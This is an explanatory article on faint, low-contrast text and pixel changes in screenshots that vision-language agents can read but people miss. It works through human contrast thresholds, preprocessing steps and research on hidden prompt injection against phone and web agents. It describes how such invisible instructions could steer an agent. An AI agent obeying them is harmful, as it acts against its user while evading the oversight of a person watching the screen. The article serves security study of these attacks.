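# Low-contrast text and pixel changes that screenshot-based AI agents read and people miss

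## Screenshot agents and the contrast people can see

A screenshot-only agent is an AI system that operates a phone, browser or desktop computer from images of the screen. It cannot read the page's code or the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the interface that an operating system or browser gives to assistive software such as screen readers. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, chooses each click and keystroke.

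Screenshots store colour differences so small that a person at the screen may not notice them, but a vision-language model may still read words drawn in those differences. If the words come from an untrusted source and the model treats them as an instruction, they are a prompt injection that the user had little chance of catching. Faint words may also change the vectors that the model's vision encoder produces from the screenshot without the model being able to say what the words are. A model may also transcribe the words correctly but ignore them and continue its task. Evidence for one of these effects does not establish another. How well people see faint text is a separate question, and vision scientists have measured it since the nineteenth century.

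### The agent's loop and the watching user

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle in which web agents work. The agent gathers content from the current page and sends it to a language model with the user's original task. The model returns one instruction, such as to click a button. The agent carries it out, then repeats the process with the changed page.

A screenshot-only agent gathers content as images. A program captures the screen and passes the image to the model, the model outputs an action and usually a pair of coordinates, and the program moves the pointer or types the text. Then the program takes a new capture. The user's request arrives as text, but all the model's information about the page arrives as pixels, whether they come from the publisher, an advertiser, a commenter or another app drawing on the same display. A wrong click also affects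 later steps, because the next capture shows the page it led to.

Other agents read the document object model (DOM), the browser's internal tree of page elements. Such an agent can target a button precisely, as Shapira and colleagues note, but may miss text inside an image. It can also read text that the browser never draws, which lets an attacker hide instructions from the user. An agent that reads screenshots sees the same pixels as the user, so a user who watches the screen ought to see every instruction the agent receives and can stop it when something looks wrong.

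That reassurance fails if nobody is watching. Shapira and colleagues assume in their threat model that the user delegates the task and does not oversee it continuously, which is why people want such agents. It also fails if the person watching cannot see what the model reads. The model receives the pixel values directly, but what the user sees also depends on the display, the viewing distance, the room lighting and the user's age and eyesight.

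### From levels to light

A screen image stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. One step on that scale is called a level. White is 255 in all three channels, black is 0 in all three, and a neutral grey has the same number in each.

Designers often specify faint text by opacity, the fraction of a drawn element's colour that the system mixes into what lies beneath:

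result = opacity × element colour + (1 − opacity) × background colour

Black text at 2% opacity on white gives 0.98 × 255 = 249.9, which rounds to 250, or 5 levels below white. The same text changes a mid-grey background of 128 by 3 levels and doesn't change a black background. Mid-grey text at 2% opacity on white also differs from its background by 3 levels. (These figures, like all the conversions that follow, are calculated.) One can therefore tell little about visibility from opacity without knowing both colours.

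Levels are not proportional to light either. The sRGB standard, which almost all screens and image files follow, spaces them more closely in the dark tones than in the bright ones. To convert a level to light, divide it by 255 to get a value V between 0 and 1, and then apply

L = ((V + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

where L is the emitted light as a fraction of the light of white. For the eleven darkest levels, 0 to 10, a straight line replaces the curve: L = V / 12.92. For colours, one converts each channel separately and adds the results with the weights 0.2126 for red, 0.7152 for green and 0.0722 for blue, because the eye draws most of its sense of brightness from the green part of the spectrum. For greys the weights make no difference.

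*The Pelli-Robson Chart* (Pelli and Robson, 2013), the instructions for a letter chart used in eye clinics, defines contrast as the difference in luminance between letter and background, divided by the luminance of the background. This ratio is called Weber contrast, and it is what "luminance contrast" always means here. For text one level below white on a white background, V is 254/255 = 0.9961, L is 0.991, and the contrast is (1 − 0.991) / 1, or about 0.9%.

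Web designers use another measure. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual standard for making pages legible to people with impaired sight, add 0.05 to the light of both colours and divide the lighter by the darker:

ratio = (L of the lighter colour + 0.05) / (L of the darker colour + 0.05)

The contrast ratio runs from 1:1 for identical colours to 21:1 for black on white. The guidelines set a minimum of 4.5:1 for ordinary text at the level that most laws and contracts require.

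| Text on background | Light of text and background (white = 1) | Luminance contrast | Accessibility ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 254 on white (1 level) | 0.991 and 1 | 0.9% | 1.01:1 |
| 250 on white (5 levels, black at 2% opacity) | 0.956 and 1 | 4.4% | 1.04:1 |
| 243 on white (12 levels) | 0.896 and 1 | 10.4% | 1.11:1 |
| 242 on white (13 levels, black at 5% opacity) | 0.888 and 1 | 11.2% | 1.12:1 |
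| 140 on mid-grey 128 (12 levels) | 0.262 and 0.216 | 21% | 1.17:1 |
| 12 on black (12 levels) | 0.0037 and 0 | depends on room light | 1.07:1 |

On a white page, the accessibility minimum of 4.5:1 corresponds to a luminance contrast of about 82%. Text far below this minimum can still be clearly visible, so failing an accessibility check doesn't show that people can't see the text.

The table also shows how much the background matters. Twelve levels on mid-grey make twice the contrast of twelve levels on white. The step in light is less than half as large (0.046 against 0.104), but it stands against a background that emits only about a fifth as much. (Text 12 levels darker than the grey, where the steps are slightly smaller, has a contrast of 19%.)

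The formula breaks down on a black background because it divides by the background's luminance, which in principle is zero. In practice, the light reaching the eye from a black screen is mostly room light reflected in the glass, plus whatever the panel leaks. Suppose white on a screen has a luminance of 200 candelas per square metre (cd/m²). Text at level 12 then emits about 0.74 cd/m². If the glass reflects 1 cd/m² of room light, the text has a contrast of 74% and is easy to see. With 10 cd/m² of reflection the contrast falls to 7.4%, and with 50 cd/m², as on a phone near a window, it falls to 1.5%. Reflection matters much less for dark text on white. If the text is twelve levels darker than the background, 10 cd/m² lowers its contrast only from 10.4% to 9.9%. The constant 0.05 in the accessibility ratio is a fixed allowance for this kind of stray light, equivalent to 10 cd/m² on this screen.

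### The contrast sensitivity function

Pelli and Bex (2013), in *Measuring contrast sensitivity*, note that Gustav Fechner, in his 1860 review, put the threshold contrast at 1% for a wide range of targets and conditions. That is still a reasonable first guess. On a white page, a 1% contrast is almost exactly a change of one level in pixel value.

The guess fails for fine detail. Researchers measure how the threshold changes with the fineness of a pattern by using gratings, which are stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave. They express fineness as the number of light-dark cycles in one degree of visual angle (roughly one centimetre seen from 57 centimetres away). They lower the contrast until the observer can only just tell the grating from a blank field. Contrast sensitivity is one divided by that contrast, and the contrast sensitivity function is this value plotted against cycles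 per degree.

Fergus Campbell and John Robson published the classic contrast sensitivity curve in 1968. It peaks at 3 cycles per degree, as *Edges and gradients in lightness illusions* reports, and falls off more gently towards coarse patterns than towards fine ones. *Beauty and the beholder*, an article on visual preference, puts the population average near 4 cycles per degree, with individual peaks from 2 to 6. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human*, put the peak between 2 and 4, depending on luminance and other conditions. They trace the loss of sensitivity at fine detail to the optics of the eye, and the loss at coarse detail to lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells of the visual system damp one another's response to gradual changes in brightness across the image.

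The same group takes 60 pixels per degree as typical of a modern monitor at its usual viewing distance. On such a monitor, people are most sensitive to stripes about 10 pixels wide (3 cycles per degree) and far less sensitive to one-pixel stripes (30 cycles per degree).

The most complete account to date is castleCSF, a model that Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024), in *castleCSF*, fitted to measurements from 18 earlier studies. It splits any difference between a pattern and its background into a brightness part, a red-green part and a yellow-violet part. Each part has its own sensitivity S, which depends on the fineness of the pattern, its flicker, its size, the brightness of the background and the pattern's distance from the point of gaze. An average observer detects the pattern when

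(S × contrast)² for brightness + (S × contrast)² for red-green + (S × contrast)² for yellow-violet = 1

A brightness difference and a colour difference that are each too faint to see alone can thus add up to a visible one. The model's typical error is 3.59 decibels, a factor of about 1.5 in contrast, which is close to the variation between observers. Any threshold for "people" is uncertain by at least that much.

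The Pelli-Robson chart directly measures how much contrast people need to read letters, which is what matters for hidden instructions. Its letters are all the same size and come in groups of three. Each group has about 70% of the contrast of the one before, a step of 0.15 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and the chart runs from 100% contrast down to 0.56%, according to *Measuring the Contrast Sensitivity Function in Non-Neovascular and Neovascular Age-Related Macular Degeneration*. The patient stands one metre away, and the white of the chart has a luminance of about 85 cd/m². The score s is the logarithmic sensitivity for the faintest group in which the patient names two of the three letters, and the threshold contrast is c = 1/10^s.

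*Contrast Sensitivity Loss in Patients With Posttreatment Lyme Disease*, which tested each eye separately, set the cutoff for impairment at a score of 1.80 for people under 60 and 1.65 for those 60 and older. These scores correspond to contrasts of 1.6% and 2.2%. The cutoffs mark the low end of normal, not the average, and people usually score 0.15 higher with both eyes open.

### Letter size, distance, brightness and age

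The letters on that chart are much larger than typical screen text. At 4.8 centimetres seen from a metre, each spans about 2.7 degrees, or some 165 pixels on a monitor with 60 pixels per degree. Smaller letters need more contrast because the detail that distinguishes them is finer, and the eye is less sensitive to fine detail. In *Higher contrast requirements for recognizing low pass–filtered letters*, Kwon and Legge (2013) cite findings that the most useful detail lies at about 1.7 cycles per letter for tiny letters and 7.7 for huge ones. For a letter 10 pixels wide on the same monitor, which spans a sixth of a degree, 1.7 cycles per letter is about 10 cycles per degree, well past the peak of the sensitivity curve.

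Legge, Rubin and Luebker (1987), in *Psychophysics of Reading-V. The Role of Contrast in Normal Vision*, measured how contrast affects reading speed. Observers with normal sight read aloud lines of text that drifted across a monitor in a dark room, and the experimenter raised the speed until they began to make mistakes. The researchers used Michelson contrast, the difference between the text and background luminances divided by their sum, which for faint text is about half the Weber contrast. With characters one degree wide, two observers read close to 300 words a minute at full contrast and still nearly 200 at a Michelson contrast of 0.10 (18% Weber). Near 0.02 (3.9% Weber), they read about 30. Low contrast slowed reading much more when characters were a quarter of a degree wide. At 0.10, one observer's speed fell to about a quarter of the full-contrast speed, and the other could not read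 at all.

Black text at 2% opacity on white has a contrast of 4.4%, so people could just about read it, slowly and with effort, if the letters were one degree wide. Text twelve levels darker than white has a contrast of 10.4%, which is lower than that of the quarter-degree text that one of the two observers could not read.

Recognising a single letter takes less contrast than reading a line. For one observer whose data Legge and colleagues analysed closely, reading took about four times as much contrast as recognising a letter, almost regardless of letter size. They also found that, for letters up to a degree wide, the size of the smallest letter a person can recognise is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of contrast. Their observers could recognise letters of about a sixteenth of a degree at full contrast. Extrapolating from that figure, a letter twelve levels below white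 must span about 0.27 degrees, or 16 pixels at 60 pixels per degree, and a letter five levels below white about 0.42 degrees, or 25 pixels. A capital letter in ordinary web text is about 11 or 12 pixels tall. The extrapolation is rough and the observers were well practised, so most people would probably need larger letters.

A user who leans in to half the viewing distance doubles the angular size of every letter, which brings 12-pixel capitals at twelve levels within the estimated limit. Ashraf and colleagues mention that sensitivity drops at short distances when the eye does not focus accurately, which slightly reduces this gain. Viewing distance does not affect the model, because its input is the grid of pixels.

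Screen brightness matters most when the screen is dim. In dim light, sensitivity to contrast rises with the square root of the light that reaches the retina, so a screen with a quarter of the light needs twice the contrast. In bright light, the threshold levels off. Dimming an office monitor by half therefore changes little, but a phone turned right down for the night can hide text that is visible on the same phone in the daytime. Glare from a bright area around a faint pattern also makes the pattern harder to see. A larger patch of the same pattern has a lower threshold, up to a size that Ashraf and colleagues call the critical area. A paragraph of faint text may therefore show as a slight stain on the page even when no single letter is legible.

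Contrast sensitivity falls with age, which puts older users at a disadvantage when reading small text on a still page. Ashraf and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the eye becoming less transparent and the pupil opening less in low light. *Efficient Characterization and Classification of Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Aging* reports that sensitivity was lower in old observers than in young ones by 0.13 to 0.21 at 0.5 cycles per degree and by 0.37 to 0.43 at 16. If these are base-10 logarithms, as is usual in the field, the older group needed about one and a half times the contrast for coarse patterns and about two and a half times for fine ones. *Multifocal intraocular lenses and retinal diseases* lists earlier studies, which do not all agree. In a 1983 study of 91 adults, sensitivity to fine patterns declined from about 40 to 50 years of age, while a 1980 study found older people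 worse only at coarse detail. The 1980 study compared 25 young observers with only 10 old ones and used flickering gratings, so it is weaker evidence about still text.

Light text on dark seems to follow similar rules. Legge and colleagues found no consistent difference between black on white and white on black, although they report a colleague's finding that people misread very faint digits more often when the digits were lighter than the background. Clinical data will not settle the question, because printed charts have only dark letters on a bright background, as Hwang and Peli (2016) point out in *Positive and negative polarity contrast sensitivity measuring app*.

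### Fine colour

A colour difference can leave brightness almost unchanged. Lowering the blue channel of white by 12 levels produces a luminance contrast of 0.75%, while the same change in green produces 7.4%. The two changes are equally large in the stored image, but a person sees the blue one mainly as a tint, and the eye resolves tints poorly.

Sensitivity to colour patterns is high for broad patches and drops off early as the pattern gets finer. Ashraf and colleagues cite an estimate that people can see red-green patterns with no brightness difference up to about 12 cycles per degree, while their brightness data extend to around 30. Cai and colleagues link the colour limit to the density of cones, the light-sensitive cells that distinguish colours. At 60 pixels per degree, a pattern of 12 cycles per degree has stripes 2.5 pixels wide. The strokes of ordinary screen text are only one or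 two pixels wide, so text that differed from its background only in a red-green tint would blur into the page for people.

Pure tints are hard to produce. Ashraf and colleagues examined two datasets of supposedly pure colour patterns and found that observers were more sensitive to fine detail than the eye's colour pathways should allow. They suspected that some brightness differences remained, because the colours had not been adjusted for each observer in either experiment. An attacker who chose one tint for all users would have the same problem.

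### Detecting and noticing

Every threshold so far comes from people who were trying to see. In the test by Pelli and Robson, the examiner points at the letter, allows several seconds for it to appear, and may suggest blinking or moving the head from side to side. The examiner may also ask whether there is a smudge, and whether it is round or square. Patients have to guess even when they believe the letters are invisible, because people who say they see nothing often name the letter correctly. A user's sincere report that the screen looked blank is therefore poor evidence that the text was below the detection threshold.

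Impressions also mislead when people try to trace their own sensitivity curve on a chart often printed in textbooks. The chart's stripes get finer from left to right and fainter from bottom to top, and readers are invited to trace the edge where the stripes vanish. Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart Is Not the Contrast Sensitivity*, had 170 people mark that edge and then take a standard test, and found that the two curves did not match.

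Foley (1981), in *Contrast detection and near threshold discrimination in human vision*, found that the detection rate rises with contrast along an S-shaped curve, so an observer sometimes detects a pattern below the threshold and sometimes misses one above it. Researchers choose by convention which point on the curve to call the threshold. On the letter chart, the criterion is two correct letters out of three; Legge and colleagues used six out of eight for single letters and 75% correct for gratings.

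None of these procedures measures noticing, which is seeing something without having been told to look for it. Noticing probably takes more contrast, because the user of an agent does not know that there is anything to find, or where, and is probably following the pointer. Sensitivity falls away from the point of gaze, and in the data that Ashraf and colleagues assembled it falls fastest for fine detail, so small, faint text in a corner of the screen is especially easy to miss. Measuring how much more contrast noticing takes requires experiments in which nobody prompts the viewer. In one such study, users failed to notice app text twelve levels from its background, but the result does not show whether they could have found the text once someone pointed at it.

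Writers on hidden text often skip the distinction and wrongly call the text invisible, for example by claiming that nobody can see text under 5% opacity. Black at 5% opacity on white has a luminance contrast of 11.2%. The chart cutoffs for impaired vision are 1.6% below the age of 60 and 2.2% above it, so large letters at that opacity have five to seven times the contrast that a person at the poor end of normal needs to name them. At 2% opacity, they have two to nearly three times the contrast needed.

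Even a one-level change may be visible to some people. On white, one level gives a contrast of 0.9%, which is too faint for someone at the cutoff but stronger than the faintest letters on the chart. Around mid-grey, it gives 1.7%. Cai and colleagues had to feed their test models finer values than 8-bit images can hold, because the steps between levels are often larger than the smallest contrast people can detect. Vision tests on ordinary monitors have the same problem, and *Light Scattering by Vitreous of Humans With Vision Degrading Myodesopsia From Floaters* describes the usual remedy, dithering, in which software mixes neighbouring pixels of different levels to produce shades in between.

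The claim that the text is invisible is better supported for text of ordinary paragraph size. By the square-root rule, a letter at 2% opacity would have to be about twice the height of a normal capital before a practised observer could recognise it at the usual distance. A user might detect that something is there but be unable to read it without moving closer or enlarging the page.

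## How a faint pixel difference survives from the screen to the model

Suppose a capital H in ordinary screen text is 12 pixels tall, with strokes one pixel wide, and is drawn 12 levels below a white background. A user at the usual distance probably couldn't read it. Before the H reaches the language model, the agent's software captures the screen, sometimes compresses the image, usually resizes it, and rescales the pixel values, which is called normalisation. The vision encoder then cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. Capture and normalisation barely change the H, but compression and resizing can weaken or erase it. Whether the H survives the encoder is harder to establish, because that depends on what the model has learned. A second H, only one level below white, shows the limit of each step.

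### Capture

The operating system combines everything on the screen into one image before the display turns it into light, and a screenshot copies that image. The copy doesn't record opacity, so the H is a group of pixels at 243 among pixels at 255 whether an app drew it in pale grey or in black at 4.7% opacity.

Because pixel values are rounded to whole levels, black text on white disappears below about 0.2% opacity, the point at which it changes a pixel by half a level. Rounding also makes curves and diagonals ragged in very faint letters. To smooth edges, software gives a pixel that is half covered by a stroke only half the difference. That is 6 levels for the 12-level H, but only half a level for the one-level H, which rounds to either zero or a full level.

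A monitor's colour profile, a file that describes how colours should appear on that type of monitor, can also alter the pixel values. *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) reports that screenshots contain the values after this conversion, so the same page gives different screenshots on different monitors. In the paper's experiments, pixel changes that ignored the conversion failed entirely. Those changes were finely tuned patterns, which are more fragile than a letter. An H that differs from its background by 12 levels keeps its shape if the profile changes the difference to 11 or 13. But where the conversion compresses the range of values, two neighbouring levels can end up at the same value, and an H that differs by only one level disappears.

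Phone agents often save the capture as a PNG file. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that request screenshots through the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool for controlling a phone from a computer, and the capture command shown in the paper writes a PNG. PNG is lossless, so the decoded image matches the original in every pixel. The statement in *When Agents See Differently* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) that a screenshot preserves text 12 levels from its background therefore follows from the file format and needs no experiment.

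Some agents then add marks to the screenshot. In the workflow Zhang and colleagues describe, the agent adds boxes and numeric labels to mark interface elements before it sends the image to the model. A label drawn over the H replaces it.

### Compression

JPEG, the other common format, saves space by discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice. It separates brightness from colour, divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from a flat tone to stripes one pixel wide. The encoder divides each pattern's strength by a fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number. This rounding, called quantisation, reduces any pattern weaker than half its step to zero.

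JPEG uses larger rounding steps for fine patterns than for coarse ones. In the JPEG standard's example table, scaled to the common quality setting of 75, the steps for vertical stripes run from 5 or 6 for the coarsest to 31 for the finest. Thin strokes are also at a disadvantage because they spread a small total difference over all the patterns, while broad bars concentrate a larger difference in the coarse patterns, where the steps are small.

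The following results, calculated with that table, are for a vertical stroke near the middle of a block and for a bar covering half a block:

| Original difference from white | One-pixel stroke after JPEG | Four-pixel bar after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level | gone | 1 level, over three of the four pixels |
| 4 levels | about 1 level, smeared over two pixels | 3 to 5 levels |
| 12 levels | about 14 levels, with ripples of about 2 levels nearby | 9 to 14 levels |

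At this setting the 12-level H stays sharp, but the one-level H vanishes no matter where its strokes fall in the block. The one-level bar survives, so large faint letters can survive when small ones at the same contrast don't. Lower quality settings use larger steps and remove more.

JPEG compression is more likely to damage text that differs from its background only in tint, because encoders usually store chrominance at half the resolution of brightness and with coarser steps. Zhang and colleagues hid some of their test text in the chrominance of screenshots. They suggest that an attacker could spread such images through messaging apps and social media, but they didn't demonstrate this. Many of those services recompress uploaded pictures, which could destroy the text before an agent captures it.

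A model's own pipeline can also compress images. The documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, describes an image-preparation routine for robot-control models that encodes each image as JPEG and decodes it before resizing. A similar step in a screenshot agent could erase the one-level H even if the original capture was a lossless PNG.

### Resizing

Shrinking an image merges neighbouring pixels. If software halves the width by averaging pairs, a one-pixel stroke at 243 and a white neighbour at 255 become a single pixel at 249, so the difference from white falls from 12 levels to 6. Shrinking to a third of the width reduces it to 4. A stroke several pixels wide keeps its full difference in the middle and softens only at the edges. This helps preserve text on phones with dense screens, where even small letters have strokes a few pixels wide.

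Real pipelines often use bicubic resampling, a weighted average over a wider area in which the outermost pixels have slightly negative weights. When it halves the width, the new pixel nearest a one-pixel stroke keeps 43% of the difference and the next one keeps 11%. The 12-level stroke therefore becomes one pixel about 5 levels below white, with a neighbour about 1 level below. The one-level stroke comes out at 254.57. A copy of the CLIP code on Hugging Face, a site that hosts model files, resizes the image before converting its whole-number levels to fractions, so 254.57 rounds to 255, which is white, and the stroke disappears.

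CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and many vision-language models use its encoder or its preprocessing constants. Hugging Face's *clip-vit-large-patch14 / preprocessor_config.json* specifies a 224 × 224 pixel image. The software shrinks the shorter side to 224 pixels and cuts a square from the centre. One phone in Zhang and colleagues' tests had a 1080 × 2280 pixel screen. A 12-pixel letter on that screen would shrink to 2.5 pixels tall and be illegible even in black, and the crop would discard more than half of the screen. Agents need models that accept larger images, which also makes faint text more likely to survive.

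Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba with public weights, keeps most of a screenshot's resolution. Wang and colleagues report that it rounds the width and height to the nearest multiple of 28. The phone screen above would become 1092 × 2268 pixels, a change of about 1% in width and 0.5% in height. The new pixel grid lines up with the old one in some places but not in others, so some strokes stay sharp and others spread over two pixels. A configuration file on Hugging Face for a model with the same image processor sets the upper limit at about 12.8 million pixels, five times as many as this screen has. Similarly, the code for Kimi-VL, another open model, shrinks an image only when it would produce more patches than a set limit, according to a mirror of the code at OneThingAI.

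Operators can lower these limits to save memory. One example in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* caps Qwen2.5-VL at 802,816 pixels. At that limit, the same phone screen would shrink to about 57% of its width and height. With simple averaging, the H would drop from 12 levels to about 7 and from 12 pixels tall to about 7. An agent with a lower limit may therefore miss faint text that another agent built on the same model can read.

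Outsiders can't do this arithmetic for closed commercial models. The companies publish some limits on image size but largely don't disclose how they preprocess images, including whether they recompress uploads and how they normalise them. Experiments give only indirect information. Several of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, some of them closed, transcribed text that differed from its background by one level, so enough of the difference must have survived preprocessing. The result doesn't show which steps the images went through or whether smaller letters would also have survived.

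### Normalisation and numerical precision

Before an image enters the encoder, software converts each channel from levels to a scale centred near zero:

normalised value = (level / 255 − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are fixed constants, 0.4815 and 0.2686 for CLIP's red channel. Subtracting the mean shifts text and background by the same amount, so only the two divisions change the difference between them. A difference of one level becomes (1 / 255) / 0.2686, or about 0.015. In principle this loses no information, because reversing the formula recovers the original levels.

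Newer models don't all use the same normalization constants. Qwen2.5-VL's image processor is configured with CLIP's values, while Hugging Face's *Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct / preprocessor_config.json* sets the mean and standard deviation to 0.5 in every channel, which maps black to −1 and white to 1.

| Difference from white | CLIP red | CLIP green | CLIP blue | Qwen3-VL, any channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
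| 1 level | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| 12 levels | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.171 | 0.094 |
| 255 levels (black) | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Spacing of bfloat16 numbers near white | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.004 |

The last row matters because many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory. The example code in Microsoft's *LLM2CLIP* loads a CLIP-based model in this format. Bfloat16 numbers have only about eight significant binary digits, and the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two. For example, the gap is 0.0078 between 1 and 2, and 0.0156 between 2 and 4.

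White normalises to 1.93 in CLIP's red channel, where one level covers almost two gaps. In green and blue, white is just above 2 (2.07 and 2.15), where one level is slightly smaller than a gap, so some neighbouring levels round to the same value, such as 253 and 254 in blue. Levels 254 and 255 remain distinct in all three channels, so the one-level H on pure white survives, though the rounding errors are large compared with the signal. The 12-level H spans between 11 and 22 gaps, so rounding does not erase it. Text on mid-grey is also safe, because the normalised values there are close to zero and one level in the red channel covers about 30 gaps.

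Rounding can do more harm deeper in the encoder if the numbers grow. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring values are 0.0625 apart, four times the original one-level difference. Software can protect sensitive steps by computing them more precisely. The CLIP code in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmselfsup.models.utils.clip* does this for layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector, by switching to 32-bit numbers and then converting the result back. Running the same model on the same faint text at both precisions would show whether rounding ever changes what it can read. Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues did not try this, so for now the effect of precision on legibility rests only on calculation.

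### Patches and projection

The encoder divides the normalised image into square patches, 14 pixels on a side in CLIP's large model and 16 in Qwen3-VL. A patch of 14 × 14 pixels with three channels contains 588 numbers. The H may fit inside one patch, but if it spans two or more, later layers have to combine its parts.

A linear projection turns each patch into a vector. Each component of the vector is a weighted sum of the patch's 588 numbers, with its own set of learned weights. The calculation has no threshold below which a difference counts as zero. A grey H in exactly the same place as a black one moves the vector away from that of the blank patch in the same direction, but only 12/255 as far, or about a twentieth. The one-level H moves it 1/255 as far. Apart from rounding, the model has the same information about the letter's shape at every contrast at this stage.

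The background is much larger than this signal. A one-pixel stroke crossing a white patch from top to bottom changes the patch's vector of 588 numbers by 48% of its length if the stroke is black, by 2.3% if it is 12 levels below white, and by 0.2% if it is one level below. The weights can isolate even the faintest stroke by cancelling the background. If the weights for one component are positive on the left of an edge and negative on the right, and add up to zero in each channel, the uniform white background contributes nothing to that component and the whole value comes from the stroke. Image models commonly learn weights of this kind in their first layer.

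### Through the layers

The projected vectors pass through a stack of layers. The encoder in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8-27B Vision*, a repackaged part of a 2026 model, has 27 layers and uses vectors of 1,152 numbers. In each layer, attention mixes information between patches, then a small network processes each patch separately. In the usual design, both steps add their results to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so a faint difference from the first layer has a direct path to the last.

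Several parts of a layer can amplify the difference. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's components and divides by their spread, so it enlarges vectors whose components vary little. Suppose black text contributes twice as much spread to a patch's vector as the background does, and the text and background patterns are unrelated. Faint text, 12 levels from white, contributes about a twentieth as much as black text. After the division, the black text contributes 0.89 and the faint text 0.09, so a 21-fold gap has shrunk to less than tenfold. If the background contributed less, the gap would shrink further.

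Attention can also amplify a small difference. It uses learned weights to score each patch against the others, then passes the scores through an exponential function. A small difference in score can then have a large effect on which patches exchange information, if training has made the weights sensitive to it.

The same processing can also suppress a faint difference. OpenMMLab's code for the small network includes the function x × sigmoid(1.702x), where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Near x = 0, a small change in x changes the output by about half as much. Near x = −3, it changes the output by only about 2% as much, and in the opposite direction. Whether the H becomes stronger or weaker therefore depends on the weights and the rest of the patch, so a diagram of the network isn't enough to predict it.

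At the end of the Qwen3.8 encoder, a component called the merger joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches and converts them into one vector of 5,120 numbers for the language model. The four patches, each 16 × 16 pixels, cover a square 32 pixels wide, which can hold several small letters. Representing all of those letters in one vector makes small text harder to read at any contrast.

The output vectors represent the screenshot. In an informal report, *HuggingFace CLIP image preprocessing differs slightly from what's in CLIP repository*, Hugging Face user thadd3us noted that two slightly different versions of the preprocessing gave slightly different CLIP vectors, but did not say whether the change affected any task.

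### Why models might read what people miss

The usual explanation is that vision-language models process pixel values without the biological limits of human vision, as Zhang and colleagues write. Li and colleagues similarly argue that a screenshot keeps differences that a display and a human eye may not convey. Part of this follows from how screenshots are made. Neighbouring pixels in a screenshot of a blank page are exactly equal, so even a one-level difference stands out, whereas a photograph of the same page would contain random differences of a few levels. Cai and colleagues point out that camera-based computer vision has to cope with lens blur, limited sensor resolution and noise from the light and the sensor. None of these affects an encoder that receives a screenshot, and no pupil or retina blurs the strokes before the encoder processes them.

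But this explains only why the difference is present in the input, not whether the encoder uses it. Cai and colleagues gave image encoders noise-free patterns, and most of the encoders still tended to be less sensitive to low contrast than people are. Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues offered the absence of biological limits as a reason for their attacks, but neither group tested it separately. One could test it by adding increasing amounts of noise to the screenshots and checking whether the faintest text is the first that models fail to read.

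There is better evidence for amplification in later layers, though not for faint words. Research on adversarial images, which Cai and colleagues cite, has repeatedly shown that barely visible changes can make a network misclassify a picture. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of change to make web agents take a chosen action. In both cases, however, an algorithm searched for pixel changes to which the network was especially sensitive, and an ordinary pale grey letter is not the product of such a search. To find out whether the layers amplify it, researchers would have to record the vectors at each layer for the same letter at different contrasts.

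Training may matter more than either. Vision-language models learn to transcribe documents, and collections of real documents contain faded receipts, poor photocopies, watermarks and text showing through from the back of the page. Developers may also vary the contrast of training images on purpose. Training a model to transcribe a crisp page and a washed-out copy identically could favor features that depend on a letter's shape and hardly at all on its contrast. That could explain why some finished models can transcribe very faint text even though image encoders trained on photographs respond weakly to faint patterns. These results are hard to compare, since one is a count of correct transcriptions and the other is a distance between vectors. None of these studies varied the training data. A fair test would train two models identically, except for leaving degraded documents out of one model's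 data, and compare the faintest text each could read.

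## Contrast sensitivity tests on vision-language models

In 2025 two research groups used methods from the study of human vision to measure how faint a pattern models can detect. Cai and colleagues measured how much a pattern changes an image encoder's output. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues asked complete vision-language models whether an image contained a pattern. Both groups found that most models were less sensitive than people, at least to coarse patterns. These results are hard to reconcile with the tests by Zhang and colleagues, in which several models transcribed text one level from its background.

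### Measuring the encoder's output

In a typical human experiment, the observer sees a patterned image and a blank one and picks the one with the pattern. An encoder can't pick, so Cai and colleagues encoded both images and measured how far apart the outputs were. Most of the patterns were Gabor patches, which are stripes that fade out towards the edge of a round window. The researchers defined each pattern in units of light, converted it to sRGB for a display whose white emits 400 cd/m², and gave the encoder an image of 224 × 224 pixels. They then wrote each output as one long vector and calculated

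difference = arccos(cosine similarity of the two vectors) / π

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, so the difference runs from 0 to 1. The researchers also tried other distances and kept this one because it agreed best with human data. The encoders would probably seem less humanlike with another measure.

Cai and colleagues checked only whether the angle grows with contrast as human visibility does, because no particular angle means "visible". At each of 20 stripe widths, they took the human threshold from castleCSF and made patterns at ten contrasts, from half to twice that threshold. An encoder scores 1 if the angle always increases with the ratio of a pattern's contrast to the human threshold, whatever the stripe width, and about 0 if the angle and the ratio are unrelated.

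The team tested 43 encoders from seven families. DINO and DINOv2 learn from images without captions, and OpenCLIP is a collection of CLIP models with public weights. SAM and SAM-2 outline objects, MAE learns by filling in missing parts of images, and SD-VAE compresses images for the Stable Diffusion image generator. The paper's total of 45 includes two reference methods: ColorVideoVDP, an image-quality measure that explicitly models human vision, and a pixel comparison that uses no encoder.

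On grey stripes, the best encoder, an OpenCLIP model, scored 0.59. Only nine of the 43 encoders beat the pixel comparison, which scored 0.47. ColorVideoVDP scored only 0.55, so a low score on this test is weak evidence that an encoder differs from people. The evidence is stronger on filtered noise, where ColorVideoVDP scored 0.78 and the best encoder 0.66.

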